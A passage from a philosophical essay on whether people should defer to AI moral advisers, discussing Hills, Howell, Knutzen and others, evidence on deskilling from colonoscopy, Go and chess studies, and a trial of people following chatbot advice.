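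Sliwa thinks the cases that disturb people involve some other fault. In one, a man sees a child drowning in a lake and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. His need to ask is disturbing, but given that need, phoning the friend is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's case involves a different fault. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and she has no reason to think that her friend is right and the others are wrong. Similarly, if some experts attribute a painting to Monet and others call it a fake, its owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. People may also ask for advice from bad motives. Sliwa imagines a woman who consults her mother on every hard moral decision so that she can blame her mother when things go wrong.

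None of these explanations fits Gary well. If he knows the app is reliable, he can trust it on controversial questions. He may not be ignorant of anything obvious, since he might only look up questions that most people find hard. He also sincerely wants to do the right thing. The closest of Sliwa's cases is Maria, who has so little confidence that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa says Maria seems to have given up as an agent, and that it would be equally troubling if she let him decide what she wore and ate. But Maria defers because she thinks she can never do anything right, whereas Gary defers after sensibly comparing his own judgement with the app's. If Gary still seems to lack something, Sliwa has not explained what it is.

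Sliwa has a better reply on moral worth. Someone who consults a reliable adviser because he wants to get the answer right does something morally worthy in doing so. If his later act falls short of full moral worth, Sliwa attributes this to his ignorance, since he would have been just as ignorant without the advice. If the man at the lake had relied on his own judgement and happened to get it right, he would still deserve blame for taking that risk. Sliwa finds it odd to worry about his moral credit at all, just as it would be odd to ask whether a poor swimmer deserves full credit for calling on someone else to jump in.

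Hills could agree that the man should phone his friend and that saving the child matters far more than his moral credit, but still think he would be a better person if he could see for himself that a child matters more than a suit.

### Whether a good explanation would supply understanding

Gary lacks understanding partly because the app gives him only answers. A perfect adviser could also give reasons. Sliwa points out that people can learn from others why an act is wrong, for example because it is cruel. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, observe that accepting on trust that an act is wrong because it is unjust is much less clearly a problem than accepting on trust only that it is wrong.

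Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching morality in *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation* (2019). Transmission, which is ordinary learning from testimony, gives the learner second-hand knowledge, whereas propagation gives first-hand knowledge. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues similarly that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential.

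Suppose the adviser tells the daughter that her father should move because he is frightened at night and no longer enjoys the house. She can follow this explanation and repeat it in her own words, but these are the easiest abilities on Hills's list. The adviser might then ask about her aunt, who falls just as often but sleeps soundly and spends every fine day in her garden. If the daughter says that the aunt should move too, the adviser can ask what the aunt would gain. After a few such conversations, the daughter might judge new cases well without relying on the adviser. She would then have acquired understanding through practice, as Hills requires. So Hills's view, if right, gives grounds for criticising a daughter who stops at the verdict, but not one who uses a perfect adviser as a teacher.

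An explanation may not be enough when the hard part is weighing the reasons, because the daughter could still be trusting the adviser to weigh them correctly. Sliwa objects in a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. Someone who has never lain awake alone listening for noises might pass every test the adviser set her about frightened old men and still learn something the first time it happened to her.

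### Four people who don't fit

Howell agrees that people who defer often lack understanding, but he doubts that this is all they lack. He imagines four people to show that understanding and the other missing quality need not occur together.

Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it. He has to decide whether to kill a healthy man whose organs would save five others. He can explain why a utilitarian would kill the man and why an opponent would refuse, but he can't decide who is right. He asks Google Morals which theory is true, learns that it is utilitarianism, and concludes that he should take the organs. If the app is right, Sam can do everything on Hills's list as well as anyone.

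Urkel also knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up whether needless pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. From answers like these he can work out and justify a whole system of ethics. He can't say why needless pain is bad, but Howell points out that most other people can't either.

Alastair has strong intuitions and a carefully argued theory, but he has made one subtle mistake, so some of his conclusions are false. Understanding requires truth, so he doesn't understand the questions he gets wrong, while Sam and Urkel do. Yet he doesn't have the fault that people find in those who defer.

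Ursula has no theory. She isn't good at explaining her actions, and leaves that to people with more training. But she reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings about it, and gives good advice. Howell finds her admirable, although by his count she lacks four of Hills's six abilities.

Howell concludes that Alastair and Ursula have something that Sam and Urkel lack, because their moral beliefs are connected to their own intuitions and feelings. Sam and Urkel are fairly convincing examples of people without this connection, but Ursula is a less convincing example of someone without understanding. Howell leaves her able to draw the right conclusion from the reasons in one case and then in similar ones, and these two abilities are probably the most useful to the people around her. Hills also allows that someone can have the relevant abilities without being able to put them into words,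 so she could say that Ursula understands a good deal.

### Autonomy, right reasons and doing one's job

Before giving his own account, Howell rejects three others. The most familiar is that Gary gives up his autonomy. But Gary freely chose to use the app, and he remains free to ignore its answer. He does depend on it, but everyone's actions depend on many outside influences, so nobody would have autonomy if such dependence were enough to destroy it.

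Another suggestion is that Gary acts for the wrong reasons. Howell replies with an example of two children who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, even though she learned this from the priest. Gary can be like Sally. Hills would not accept this reply, because her own example of the problem is a shopkeeper who correctly believes that giving the right change is right. For her, Sally would have to tell the truth because of whatever makes lying wrong, such as the harm it does to trust. Howell's reply shows that Gary need not act for a bad reason, but he may still lack the best ones.

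The third suggestion is that Gary neglects his job as a moral agent. Howell imagines a surgeon who comes in with a medical textbook. Even if he follows it flawlessly, he isn't much of a surgeon, because he ought to know these things himself. But nobody would object if a surgeon who doubted his competence resigned. Gary can say that he never signed up to be a deep moral thinker and would be bad at it, so he resigns and will follow the app to make sure he acts correctly. People are less ready to accept his resignation. The fact that everyone is a moral agent doesn't explain why, since everyone also has a body, and people happily leave its care to doctors. The job account therefore assumes that people can't leave moral thinking to someone else, when it should explain why they can't.

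### Howell's answer: beliefs cut off from character

Howell thinks the moral beliefs a person holds by deference are largely isolated from that person's character. He takes his account of virtue mainly from the philosopher Julia Annas. A generous woman reliably gives when she should, is glad to do it, and believes it is right. Her beliefs, feelings and habits support one another. Gary has one virtue, since he wants true moral beliefs and is good at getting them. When he gives money because the app told him to, his gift reflects that virtue but not generosity.

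Deference can go wrong in five ways on this account, though few cases involve all of them:

- **It can reveal a lack of virtue.** Someone who has to look up the way to Boston is short of information. Someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad probably lacks the ordinary feelings about it.
- **It can bypass virtues that a person has.** The daughter may be kind, but if she settles every question about her father with the app, her decisions don't come from her kindness.
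- **It can produce a virtuous belief and a virtuous act without the virtue.** Gary might give generously and resent every penny.
- **It can leave a belief unconnected to the person's other beliefs.** Gary may not notice that the only good reason for his new belief counts against an old one, and he won't know what the new belief implies elsewhere.
- **It can undermine virtues or stop them developing.** If he has the belief without the feelings, he is in a poor position to feel or act reliably.

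Howell illustrates the gap between belief and feeling with Verdi's opera *Aida*. Someone indifferent to opera might believe an expert who says *Aida* is a great work, yet have no desire to hear it. Similarly, a man might learn from Google Morals that he should give much of his wealth to the needy and feel no inclination to do so. This gap matters more for virtue than for skill. A tennis champion who would rather go shopping is still skilful, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child is not virtuous, even if he is good at saving people.

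Kant might object that feelings are unnecessary. He described a man so overcome by his own sorrows that he feels nothing for others, but who helps them anyway, purely from duty. Only then, Kant said, does the man's action have genuine moral worth. Howell can agree about the action, since he claims only that the man would be better, and probably more reliable, if he also felt some sympathy.

A perfect adviser would reduce some of these problems. If Gary gradually replaced his old beliefs with the app's answers, his beliefs would no longer conflict, because they would all be true. He still wouldn't see how they fitted together, but he could look up each new case. The app could not make him glad to give, though a good one might suggest that he spend an afternoon at a food bank.

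In her survey, Hills doubts that these problems are peculiar to deference. A woman might "just see" that she should help the needy but not care very much, and her intuitive belief might be unconnected to the rest of her moral views. Someone who accepts a true belief on trust could also later acquire the feelings that belong with it. On this last point, Howell doubts that a person still holds a belief on someone else's word once it is properly connected with her feelings, motives and other values. But that answer makes the moment of deferring seem less important than what she does afterwards.

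### Twenty years on the same authority

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen bases his account on the difference between forming a moral belief by deference and continuing to hold it by deference. If someone tells you about the mating habits of arctic foxes, and 20 years later you still believe it only because she said so, nobody will mind. Suppose she also tells you that it would be wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction. It seems disappointing if her word is still your only reason for believing this after 20 years. If you had since thought about the question and seen the reasons for yourself, it would hardly matter how you first acquired the belief.

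Like Fileva, Knutzen defends a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh. He thinks neither understanding nor virtue can justify that presumption. Understanding is hard to achieve, and some people are much more likely than others to succeed. If understanding were the reason not to defer, people with less education or intelligence would have less reason to think for themselves, which Knutzen finds dubious. A patient adviser might reduce this difference by helping more people understand.

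He objects that virtue and moral worth come too late in the explanation. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change because it is fair to the customer shows virtue, and the fairness explains the virtue. Likewise, we need to know when deferring is appropriate before we can say whether it is virtuous. Someone who defers because she is determined not to wrong anyone may be acting very well.

Knutzen bases the presumption instead on an ideal of moral agency that he finds in how people raise children. When Johnny hits Suzy, his parents tell him to stop, but they also ask how he would feel if she hit him, because they want him eventually to judge such things for himself. Knutzen thinks four values underlie this ideal.

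He begins with people's ability to justify their conduct to one another. Tammy is a vegetarian because a thoughtful friend told her that eating meat is wrong. If someone challenges her, she can probably think of some arguments, but they aren't why she holds the belief. Her friend's opinion is evidence that good reasons exist, but in a discussion people want to hear the reasons themselves. A perfect adviser's opinion would be much stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't give Tammy those reasons.

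Knutzen also thinks that independent thinkers help a society correct its moral mistakes. When many people defer, fewer minds work on each problem, they think more alike, and one person's error can spread to everyone. The same could be true in science, but Knutzen argues that most people can't contribute to science, whereas ordinary adults can contribute to moral discussion because they use moral concepts all their lives. This argument is much weaker if the adviser is perfect, because it would have no errors to spread, and the gap between experts and ordinary people that Knutzen finds only in science might appear in ethics too. For real AI systems, this may be his strongest argument, since millions of people could take the same mistake from one model.

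The third value is a deeper kind of participation in morality. Knutzen imagines a society whose members must hop on one foot at bus stops and tap their heads in queues. They shun anyone who fails to do so, and have no idea what the rules are for. Moral rules also bind everyone and carry heavy penalties, but people can usually find out what justifies them. Someone who follows moral rules without knowing their justification is only partly an insider. Gary would be in this position even though the rules he followed, unlike those of the imagined society, had a point.

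Finally, deferring too much makes people worse at moral reasoning. Knutzen compares a person's moral beliefs to a map and says that someone who fills it in with other people's answers will explain less and cope less well with new cases. He cites research in which people who looked for explanations were more likely to discover general rules. Gary needs this ability less while he has the app, but he would still need it to justify himself to others or to see the point of the rules he follows.

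Knutzen's account fits the daughter's situation well. If she has to decide before the hospital discharges her father, she can accept the adviser's verdict and think it through later. Knutzen would object if, years afterwards, she still couldn't say why her father had needed to leave his house.

### When somebody else would bear the cost

Enoch's argument for deferring is strongest when other people would suffer from a mistake. Hills, Howell and Knutzen mostly describe things that Gary lacks. This leaves open whether any of those things gives him a reason to ignore a perfect adviser when doing so could harm someone else.

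The philosopher Karen Jones describes a case in which it seems clear that a man should listen to others. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. When the women he lives with tell him that some of the men who want to join the household are sexist, he often can't see why. Jones thinks he should believe them. If he insisted on understanding first, the women would have to live with the men he had let in.

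Refusing to believe the women would not give Peter any more understanding either. Sreenivasan made this point about his host, and *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes it against Hills. If Peter wants practice in judging for himself, he can try to see what the women have noticed. If he practised by overruling them, they would bear the consequences of his mistakes.

Hills's view that a bare verdict is the wrong kind of reason applies only to people who can make up their own minds properly, so it doesn't support the daughter if she disagrees with a perfect adviser. In that case she has made a mistake somewhere. And since nobody can understand why something false is true, she has no understanding to lose by accepting the adviser's verdict.

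Howell's account doesn't support ignoring the adviser either, since he finds the defect in the person, not the act. He does identify a risk to others, because people who believe something without caring about it may not act on it for long. The daughter might accept on the app's word that she should visit her father every Sunday, but be missing every other visit by autumn. Her father would be better off if she wanted to come, but he would see even less of her if she ignored the advice. Her lack of feeling is therefore a reason to work on her feelings and to put the visits in her diary.

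Only Knutzen argues directly that people may expose others to some risk for the sake of thinking for themselves. He compares moral agents to parents, who may bring up their own children even if someone else would do it better. In his view, people must take reasonable care not to wrong others, but they need not live the morally safest lives possible. He accepts that they should defer when they have to act, the stakes are substantial, and they reasonably believe someone else is better placed to judge. One of his examples is deciding whether to end life support for someone in a coma. The decision about the father is less extreme, but it seems to meet all three conditions.

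The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks. People accept the risk partly because children usually gain something from being with their own parents, whereas the women in Peter's house gain nothing from his independence. And a father who knows that the doctor is right about his child's medicine is not entitled to choose a different one just to exercise his judgement as a parent.

Knutzen's argument is more plausible when little is at stake. Suppose the daughter snaps at a care worker and wonders whether she owes an apology. It seems reasonable for her to work this out for herself rather than ask the adviser straight away, even though she might get it wrong and leave the care worker slightly hurt. But if she does ask, and it tells her to apologise, she can't ignore the answer on the ground that she is thinking for herself, because she now knows she owes the apology. She would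 still need to think before apologising, since an apology means little from someone who can't say what she is sorry for.

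## The judge who no longer judges, and whether judgement fades without practice

If the daughter works out for herself whether she owes a care worker an apology, she gets practice in judging as well as an answer. In 2022, Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued that people will become worse at practical judgement because AI is taking such practice away from them. They illustrate the loss with the example of a judge who resigned when she could no longer use her judgement.

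Eisikovits and Feldman retell the story of Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, which they take from the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe. A man called Michael had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer thought the robbery was out of character and gave him eleven months, less than the minimum sentence, and he was allowed out of jail during the day to work. He served his time and found a new job, and his family recovered. But the prosecution appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum. Forer imposed it and then left the bench.

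Eisikovits and Feldman think a sentencing rule is similar enough to machine learning to compare the two, because both replace a person's judgement with a procedure. They say that such procedures demoralise officials in two senses: officials lose heart, and their work no longer involves moral thinking. Both could happen even if every sentence were fair.

The story gives their argument only limited support. Forer still had her judgement when she resigned and had lost only the authority to use it. She also didn't defer in belief, because she imposed the sentence without thinking it right. The story is moving largely because the minimum was too harsh for Michael, whereas Eisikovits and Feldman want to know what people lose when an algorithm decides as well as they do or better. A closer case would be a system that also recommended eleven months with days out to work. Forer might have been glad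 to sign that sentence, or she might have felt that anyone could now do her job. If anyone's judgement faded, it would more likely be that of a judge appointed 20 years later who had only ever signed what the system recommended.

### How the loss is supposed to happen

Eisikovits and Feldman rely on Aristotle's claim that using reason well is the human function. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

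1. People learn to judge well, and acquire virtues such as generosity, by making many particular judgements.
2. They make many of these judgements at work, when they hire, lend or punish.
3. Organisations are handing such decisions to algorithms, which make them increasingly well.
4. People therefore get less practice and gradually lose the ability.
5. The loss may spread to private life, where people still decide for themselves.
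6. Judging well is part of living well, so people lose something important even if the algorithms' decisions are fairer than theirs.

Eisikovits and Feldman illustrate the first step by imagining that a charity for the orphans of police officers rings to ask for money. To give the right amount, a person has to consider whether the request is reliable, what she still has to pay for this month, how much she has already given away and how this cause compares with others. She is stingy if she gives nothing and extravagant if she bankrupts herself. She becomes generous by repeatedly judging such requests well. They point out that a machine-learning system develops in a similar way, by making small changes to the weight it gives each factor. They conclude that a machine can take over the judgement without acquiring the virtue.

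Aristotle adds a condition to the first step. He says that playing the lyre makes people good or bad players, depending on how well they play, which is why they need teachers. Practice therefore helps only if people somehow learn to correct their mistakes. A bank manager who has spent 30 years turning down good borrowers because of their accents has had plenty of practice, but it hasn't taught him to judge borrowers well, so he would lose no good judgement if the bank gave his decisions to an algorithm.

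Eisikovits and Feldman offer the fifth step as a possibility, and it depends on how general practical judgement is. If approving loans made someone a better parent, giving it up might make her a worse one. But if it taught her only about loans, leaving them to the bank's software would not affect her parenting. Aristotle thought practical wisdom concerned the good life as a whole, which favours the view that judgement carries over from one area to another. This is less certain if wisdom is like firefighters' expertise, since skill at spotting a dangerous roof may not help a firefighter deal with a frightened parent.

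The second step applies to fewer people than it may seem. Eisikovits and Feldman say that many people sharpen their judgement in middle-management jobs, but most people have never sentenced a robber or approved a loan. Most of their practical judgements are about family, friends and neighbours, which lending software doesn't affect. An adviser on the daughter's phone could affect all of these judgements. In this respect, the argument is stronger against AI advisers than against the algorithms it was written about.

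In another respect it is weaker, because the daughter still has to decide after consulting an adviser, whereas a bank manager has no decision left to make once the bank automates lending. The daughter can argue with the adviser or ignore it, so how much practice she loses depends on how she uses it. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang answers Eisikovits and Feldman by arguing that artificial moral agents could help people cultivate practical wisdom under the right accountability structure.

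### Fairer decisions and more free time

Eisikovits and Feldman consider what they call a powerful objection. Human misjudgement hurts people, such as borrowers whom a prejudiced manager turns away. If an algorithm would treat them better, it may seem self-indulgent to worry about the manager's practical wisdom. Perhaps the virtuous thing would be to let the algorithm decide.

They reply that people value the ability to judge as well as good outcomes, so society should at least seriously discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth the loss. They also cite Rousseau's idea that technological progress rarely comes without some regress. But neither point settles that question. Suppose a judge wrongly sends ten people to prison each year and an algorithm would wrongly send only five. The other five can fairly ask why they should go to prison so that the judge can flourish. Enoch's argument about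 the risk to other people applies to a profession as well as to one daughter.

Eisikovits and Feldman have a better reply, which is that the loss may spread. If people who stop judging at work become worse parents and friends, others suffer too, and better decisions at the bank have to be weighed against worse ones at home. Others also suffer if people lose the ability to correct the machine. The doctor reading hip X-rays improved on her system by overriding it only when she had information it lacked. If lack of practice made her no more accurate than the system in those cases, her overrides would not improve the results.

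This reply fails if the adviser is perfect, because a perfect adviser would never need correcting and could help people at home as well as at work. Eisikovits and Feldman would then have to rely on the claim that judging is part of living well. Tsai and Ku, two philosophers who agree that AI may undermine practical wisdom, think the critic deserves a better answer than that claim.

Another objection is that automation may give people better opportunities to use their judgement. Some might move up to more strategic work. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that not everyone can become a strategist, and that companies want AI largely because it lets them produce the same things with fewer people. Others might develop their judgement through hobbies, art or family life. Eisikovits and Feldman say this depends on the hope that governments will make secure leisure widespread and that people will use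 it actively. Meanwhile, they say, the losses in skill and judgement are "concrete and ongoing".

They are right that free time is no use to someone who can't pay the rent. But family life can demand more practical judgement than many jobs do. If the daughter's job were automated and she spent the time with her father, she would probably have more hard decisions to make, and they would be about someone she knows well. Whether people are already losing judgement is a question of fact, which neither Forer's resignation nor an argument from Aristotle can settle.

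Apps that track sleep, diet and exercise also give people new decisions to make. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that these decisions all concern the user themselves, whereas people develop practical judgement by dealing with others in a variety of situations. They fear that such apps make people more self-important just as their judgement declines. They offer no evidence that the apps make people self-important, but their reply is useful because it shows how a person can make more decisions than ever and still not get the kind of practice she needs.

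### Moral skills

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015) had already written about "moral deskilling", but she thought technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them. She regards these skills as prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character. Having them doesn't make someone virtuous, since a confidence trickster may be excellent at noticing when an old man is frightened, but someone who never notices it can't be reliably kind. Vallor's examples of technologies that might change moral skills include automated weapons, new media and social robots. She doubts that market and cultural forces alone will produce the improvements, and suggests that people may have to intervene.

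Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply Vallor's idea to AI moral advisers. They compare these advisers with satellite navigation, which makes people who use it constantly worse at finding their own way. Losing that skill may not matter much, because people want it only to get somewhere, and they may become better at using their phones instead. Landes and colleagues think moral skills also have value in themselves, so getting better at something else, such as cooking, would not make up for losing them. They quote Vallor's remark that we would be "diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly and compassionately without a machine's help.

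Landes and colleagues describe two possible results of relying on an adviser that never explains itself. If the user loses access to it, she may go back to judging as she did before, because she has learned nothing. Or she may judge worse than she did before. Only the second is deskilling, and to detect it, researchers have to compare people's unaided performance before and after they used the adviser.

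Vallor also supervises Andrew Zelny's doctoral project on how technology affects practical wisdom. According to Technomoral Futures' description of the project, *Technologically Mediated Phronesis and the Necessity for Mindful Design*, Zelny argues that technology shapes both how practical reasoning develops and what it is like, and that designers have a moral duty to promote practical wisdom. His article *Offloading Wisdom* (2025) is about four relations between people and technology that affect practical wisdom.

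Technology can change how someone reasons without taking any decisions away from her. Suppose the daughter has an app that counts her father's falls. She still decides everything herself, but when she thinks about him, she may now think first of falls because the app shows her that number. She might not notice that he has stopped ringing his friends. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument about practice would not cover this change, since she makes as many judgements as before.

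### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and remove them. Many clinics now have AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help after getting used to it.

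Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for 27.6 years on average.

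Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Before they had any AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI made doctors worse while they were using it. But the later months alone would make the AI look helpful, which suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

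The centres also performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795), mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The fall was largest in the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate in both periods, about six per 100 colonoscopies.

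*Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and called it an early signal. Some evidence points the other way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. It would be odd for someone to forget in three months what she had done for almost 30 years. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who thought over-reliance might partly explain it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they must work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms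 detected less when they expected AI support.

A doctor who has only become less attentive might recover as soon as she knows the AI is gone for good, but one who has lost the skill would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues can't tell which happened. Researchers could find out by taking the AI away for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovers. In either case, patients whose adenomas were missed before detection recovered would be worse off.

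### Go players and chess grandmasters

Professional Go players seem to have improved since machines overtook them. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals began to train with programs stronger than any human.

Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They estimated the quality of each move by comparing it with what a superhuman program would have played. Move quality had been fairly flat for decades but rose after 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. The researchers' tests suggested that players had done more than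 memorise the program's moves.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more mixed picture of what the players learned. The researchers examined professional games from 1980 to 2026, treating each position as a network of groups of stones and contested areas. To measure the links, they added a stone at a random empty point, used the program KataGo to estimate how control of the board would change, and repeated this many times. Two groups had a strong link if they were close together and the same stones tended to affect both. The researchers calculated the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which they call strategic tension. It is high when a single move could affect many parts of the board.

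Professionals after 2016 kept this tension higher than their predecessors did, and almost as high as the program Leela Zero did. High tension alone doesn't show skill, since random moves produce even more and beginners' games have more than masters' games. But beginners create it by fighting over every corner, while modern professionals leave several parts of the board unsettled in a coordinated way, much as the programs do.

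The players have not become as good as the programs at handling such positions. In evenly balanced games, they still make steadily more errors through the late middle game, while strong programs continue to make few. It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Tension began to rise around 2008, when Go programs were improving but could not yet beat top professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo may have sped up a change that had already begun for other reasons.

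Chess provides a more direct test of teaching. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have developed ideas that do not appear in any chess book. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal representations for concepts that were new and teachable, and chose positions that illustrated them.

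Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment, described in Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint. They tried to find the best moves on their own, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, although the preprint also describes a case in which a player failed to learn. With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with similar puzzles. Still, some of the best players in the world seem to have learned from a machine's solutions and used what they learned without its help.

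### Why some people improved and others got worse

The timing of the AI's help probably matters more than whether the AI is better than its users. Its superiority can't explain the difference between these cases, because it was clearest with the Go players, who improved. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in medicine, describes a common view that doctors lose skill when automation deprives them of repetition, correction and consolidation. When AI marks an adenoma during a colonoscopy, the doctor loses the chance to find it first, and nobody tells her what she has missed when the AI is off. A professional Go player has to choose every move alone in a tournament and can use a program afterwards to find his mistakes, so he gets as much practice as before and much better correction.

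The players also have a stronger reason to stay good without the machine, since they can't use it in competition. An endoscopist cares about her patients, but if she will have the AI again tomorrow, she has less reason to practise finding adenomas unaided.

Some of the difference may come from whom the researchers compared. Budzyń and colleagues followed the same doctors over a few months, whereas Cerioli and colleagues compared professionals from different periods, including young players who grew up with the programs. An older player whose game got worse might have stopped appearing in tournaments. The Go results are therefore better evidence that AI can raise the standard of a profession than that it improves each person in it.

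If timing is what matters, the same adviser could weaken or strengthen the daughter's judgement. If she asks it what to do before thinking about the question herself, she is in the endoscopist's position. If she first writes down what she would do and why, and then asks what she has overlooked, she is more like the Go player.

### From technical skill to practical wisdom

Some writers apply the endoscopy results beyond colonoscopy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* treats them as a warning that therapists who rely on AI could become worse at diagnosis, though it presents this only as a possibility. It describes the fall as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the detection rate, which does not measure accuracy, fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. Extending the results to practical wisdom is a bigger step than extending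 them to therapists' diagnoses.

The daughter can't learn from her decisions the way a Go player learns from his moves. A program can estimate within seconds how much a move reduced his chance of winning, and both players agree about what counts as winning. If her father moves out and is lonely, she may find out a year later, but she will never know how he would have fared at home. Even if she did, she and her brother might disagree about whether two more years in his own house were worth a broken hip.

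If she asked the adviser to correct her, she would learn to agree with it. That would be an excellent education if the adviser were perfect. But if it gave safety slightly too much weight, she would learn to do the same, and nothing that happened to her father would clearly show her the mistake. Landes and colleagues suggest that AI might offer people new ways of thinking morally, as it gave Go players new strategies. But a Go player can test a strange move by seeing whether it wins, and there is no such test for a strange moral idea.

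Poor feedback also weakens the argument that AI deskills people. If people seldom learn whether they judged well, years of practice may not have taught them much, and they have less to lose by giving it up. Forer learned what happened to Michael, but a judge may never find out what happened to most of the people she sentences. Defenders of practice can reply that people also learn from conversation, criticism and regret. The daughter may learn a great deal from her father's face when she first mentions a care home, long before anyone knows whether the move was wise.

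Practical wisdom also includes knowing what to aim at. An endoscopist who gets worse at finding adenomas still knows that she is looking for them. Someone who loses practical wisdom might start to care about the wrong things, and would then be a poor judge of whether she had lost anything. Researchers could measure some of the skills involved, such as recognising fear or predicting what a parent will mind, but they would struggle to produce a single figure like the detection rate, because they would first have to agree on which judgements were right.

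The endoscopy study may be most relevant to practical wisdom if the doctors became less attentive but kept their skill. Vallor says acting morally takes "discerning attention" to what matters in a particular situation, and the daughter needs this attention before she can ask an adviser anything. If she comes to expect her phone to tell her when something is wrong, she may watch her father less closely. She could do this without becoming worse at weighing reasons, and might not realise it until he mentioned that he had been unhappy for months.

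## What people do with AI advice on personal and moral decisions

The daughter might rely on her phone to tell her when her father is unhappy, or she might treat its advice as one opinion among several. Many people now ask AI for such advice, and researchers have begun to study what they do with it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people wanted to know what to do in their own lives in about 6% of a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of these requests, relationships for 12% and money for 11%.

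The studies all tested ordinary chatbots, not a superintelligent adviser, and nobody had shown the users that the chatbots had better judgement than people. The results therefore show how people treat an adviser whose quality they don't know, not whether it would be right to defer to a perfect one. The first users of a superintelligence probably wouldn't know its quality either.

### How many people follow the advice

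The best evidence comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, while a control group chatted to it about hobbies. The researchers varied whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it had to make concrete suggestions, and whether it could see the person's details and answers. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported back on whether they had followed the model's advice.

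Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about hobbies. The rate was slightly higher when the model had personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). The other two instructions made no reliable difference.

The high figure for hobbies suggests that people can follow advice by doing something minor. The chatbot made suggestions in these conversations too, and someone who later tried a new recipe could truthfully say she had followed one. The results also rely on self-reports, and some participants may have wanted to give the answer they thought the study expected. Nobody in the trial took the same problem to a friend or a counsellor, so the trial can't show that people follow a machine more readily than a person.

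People can also follow advice without deferring to it. A man who follows a chatbot's advice to go to bed earlier may have known for years that he should, in which case he believes it for his own reasons.

Participants were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users do not adjust their reliance to what is at stake. The worry is reasonable, but high stakes are mainly a reason to check advice, and to reject it only if it fails the check. Someone who left her job may have first spent a week discussing the chatbot's suggestion with her husband, but the trial did not record how people decided. Most of the problems were also fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions like moving a parent into care.

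### Whether the advice has to be good

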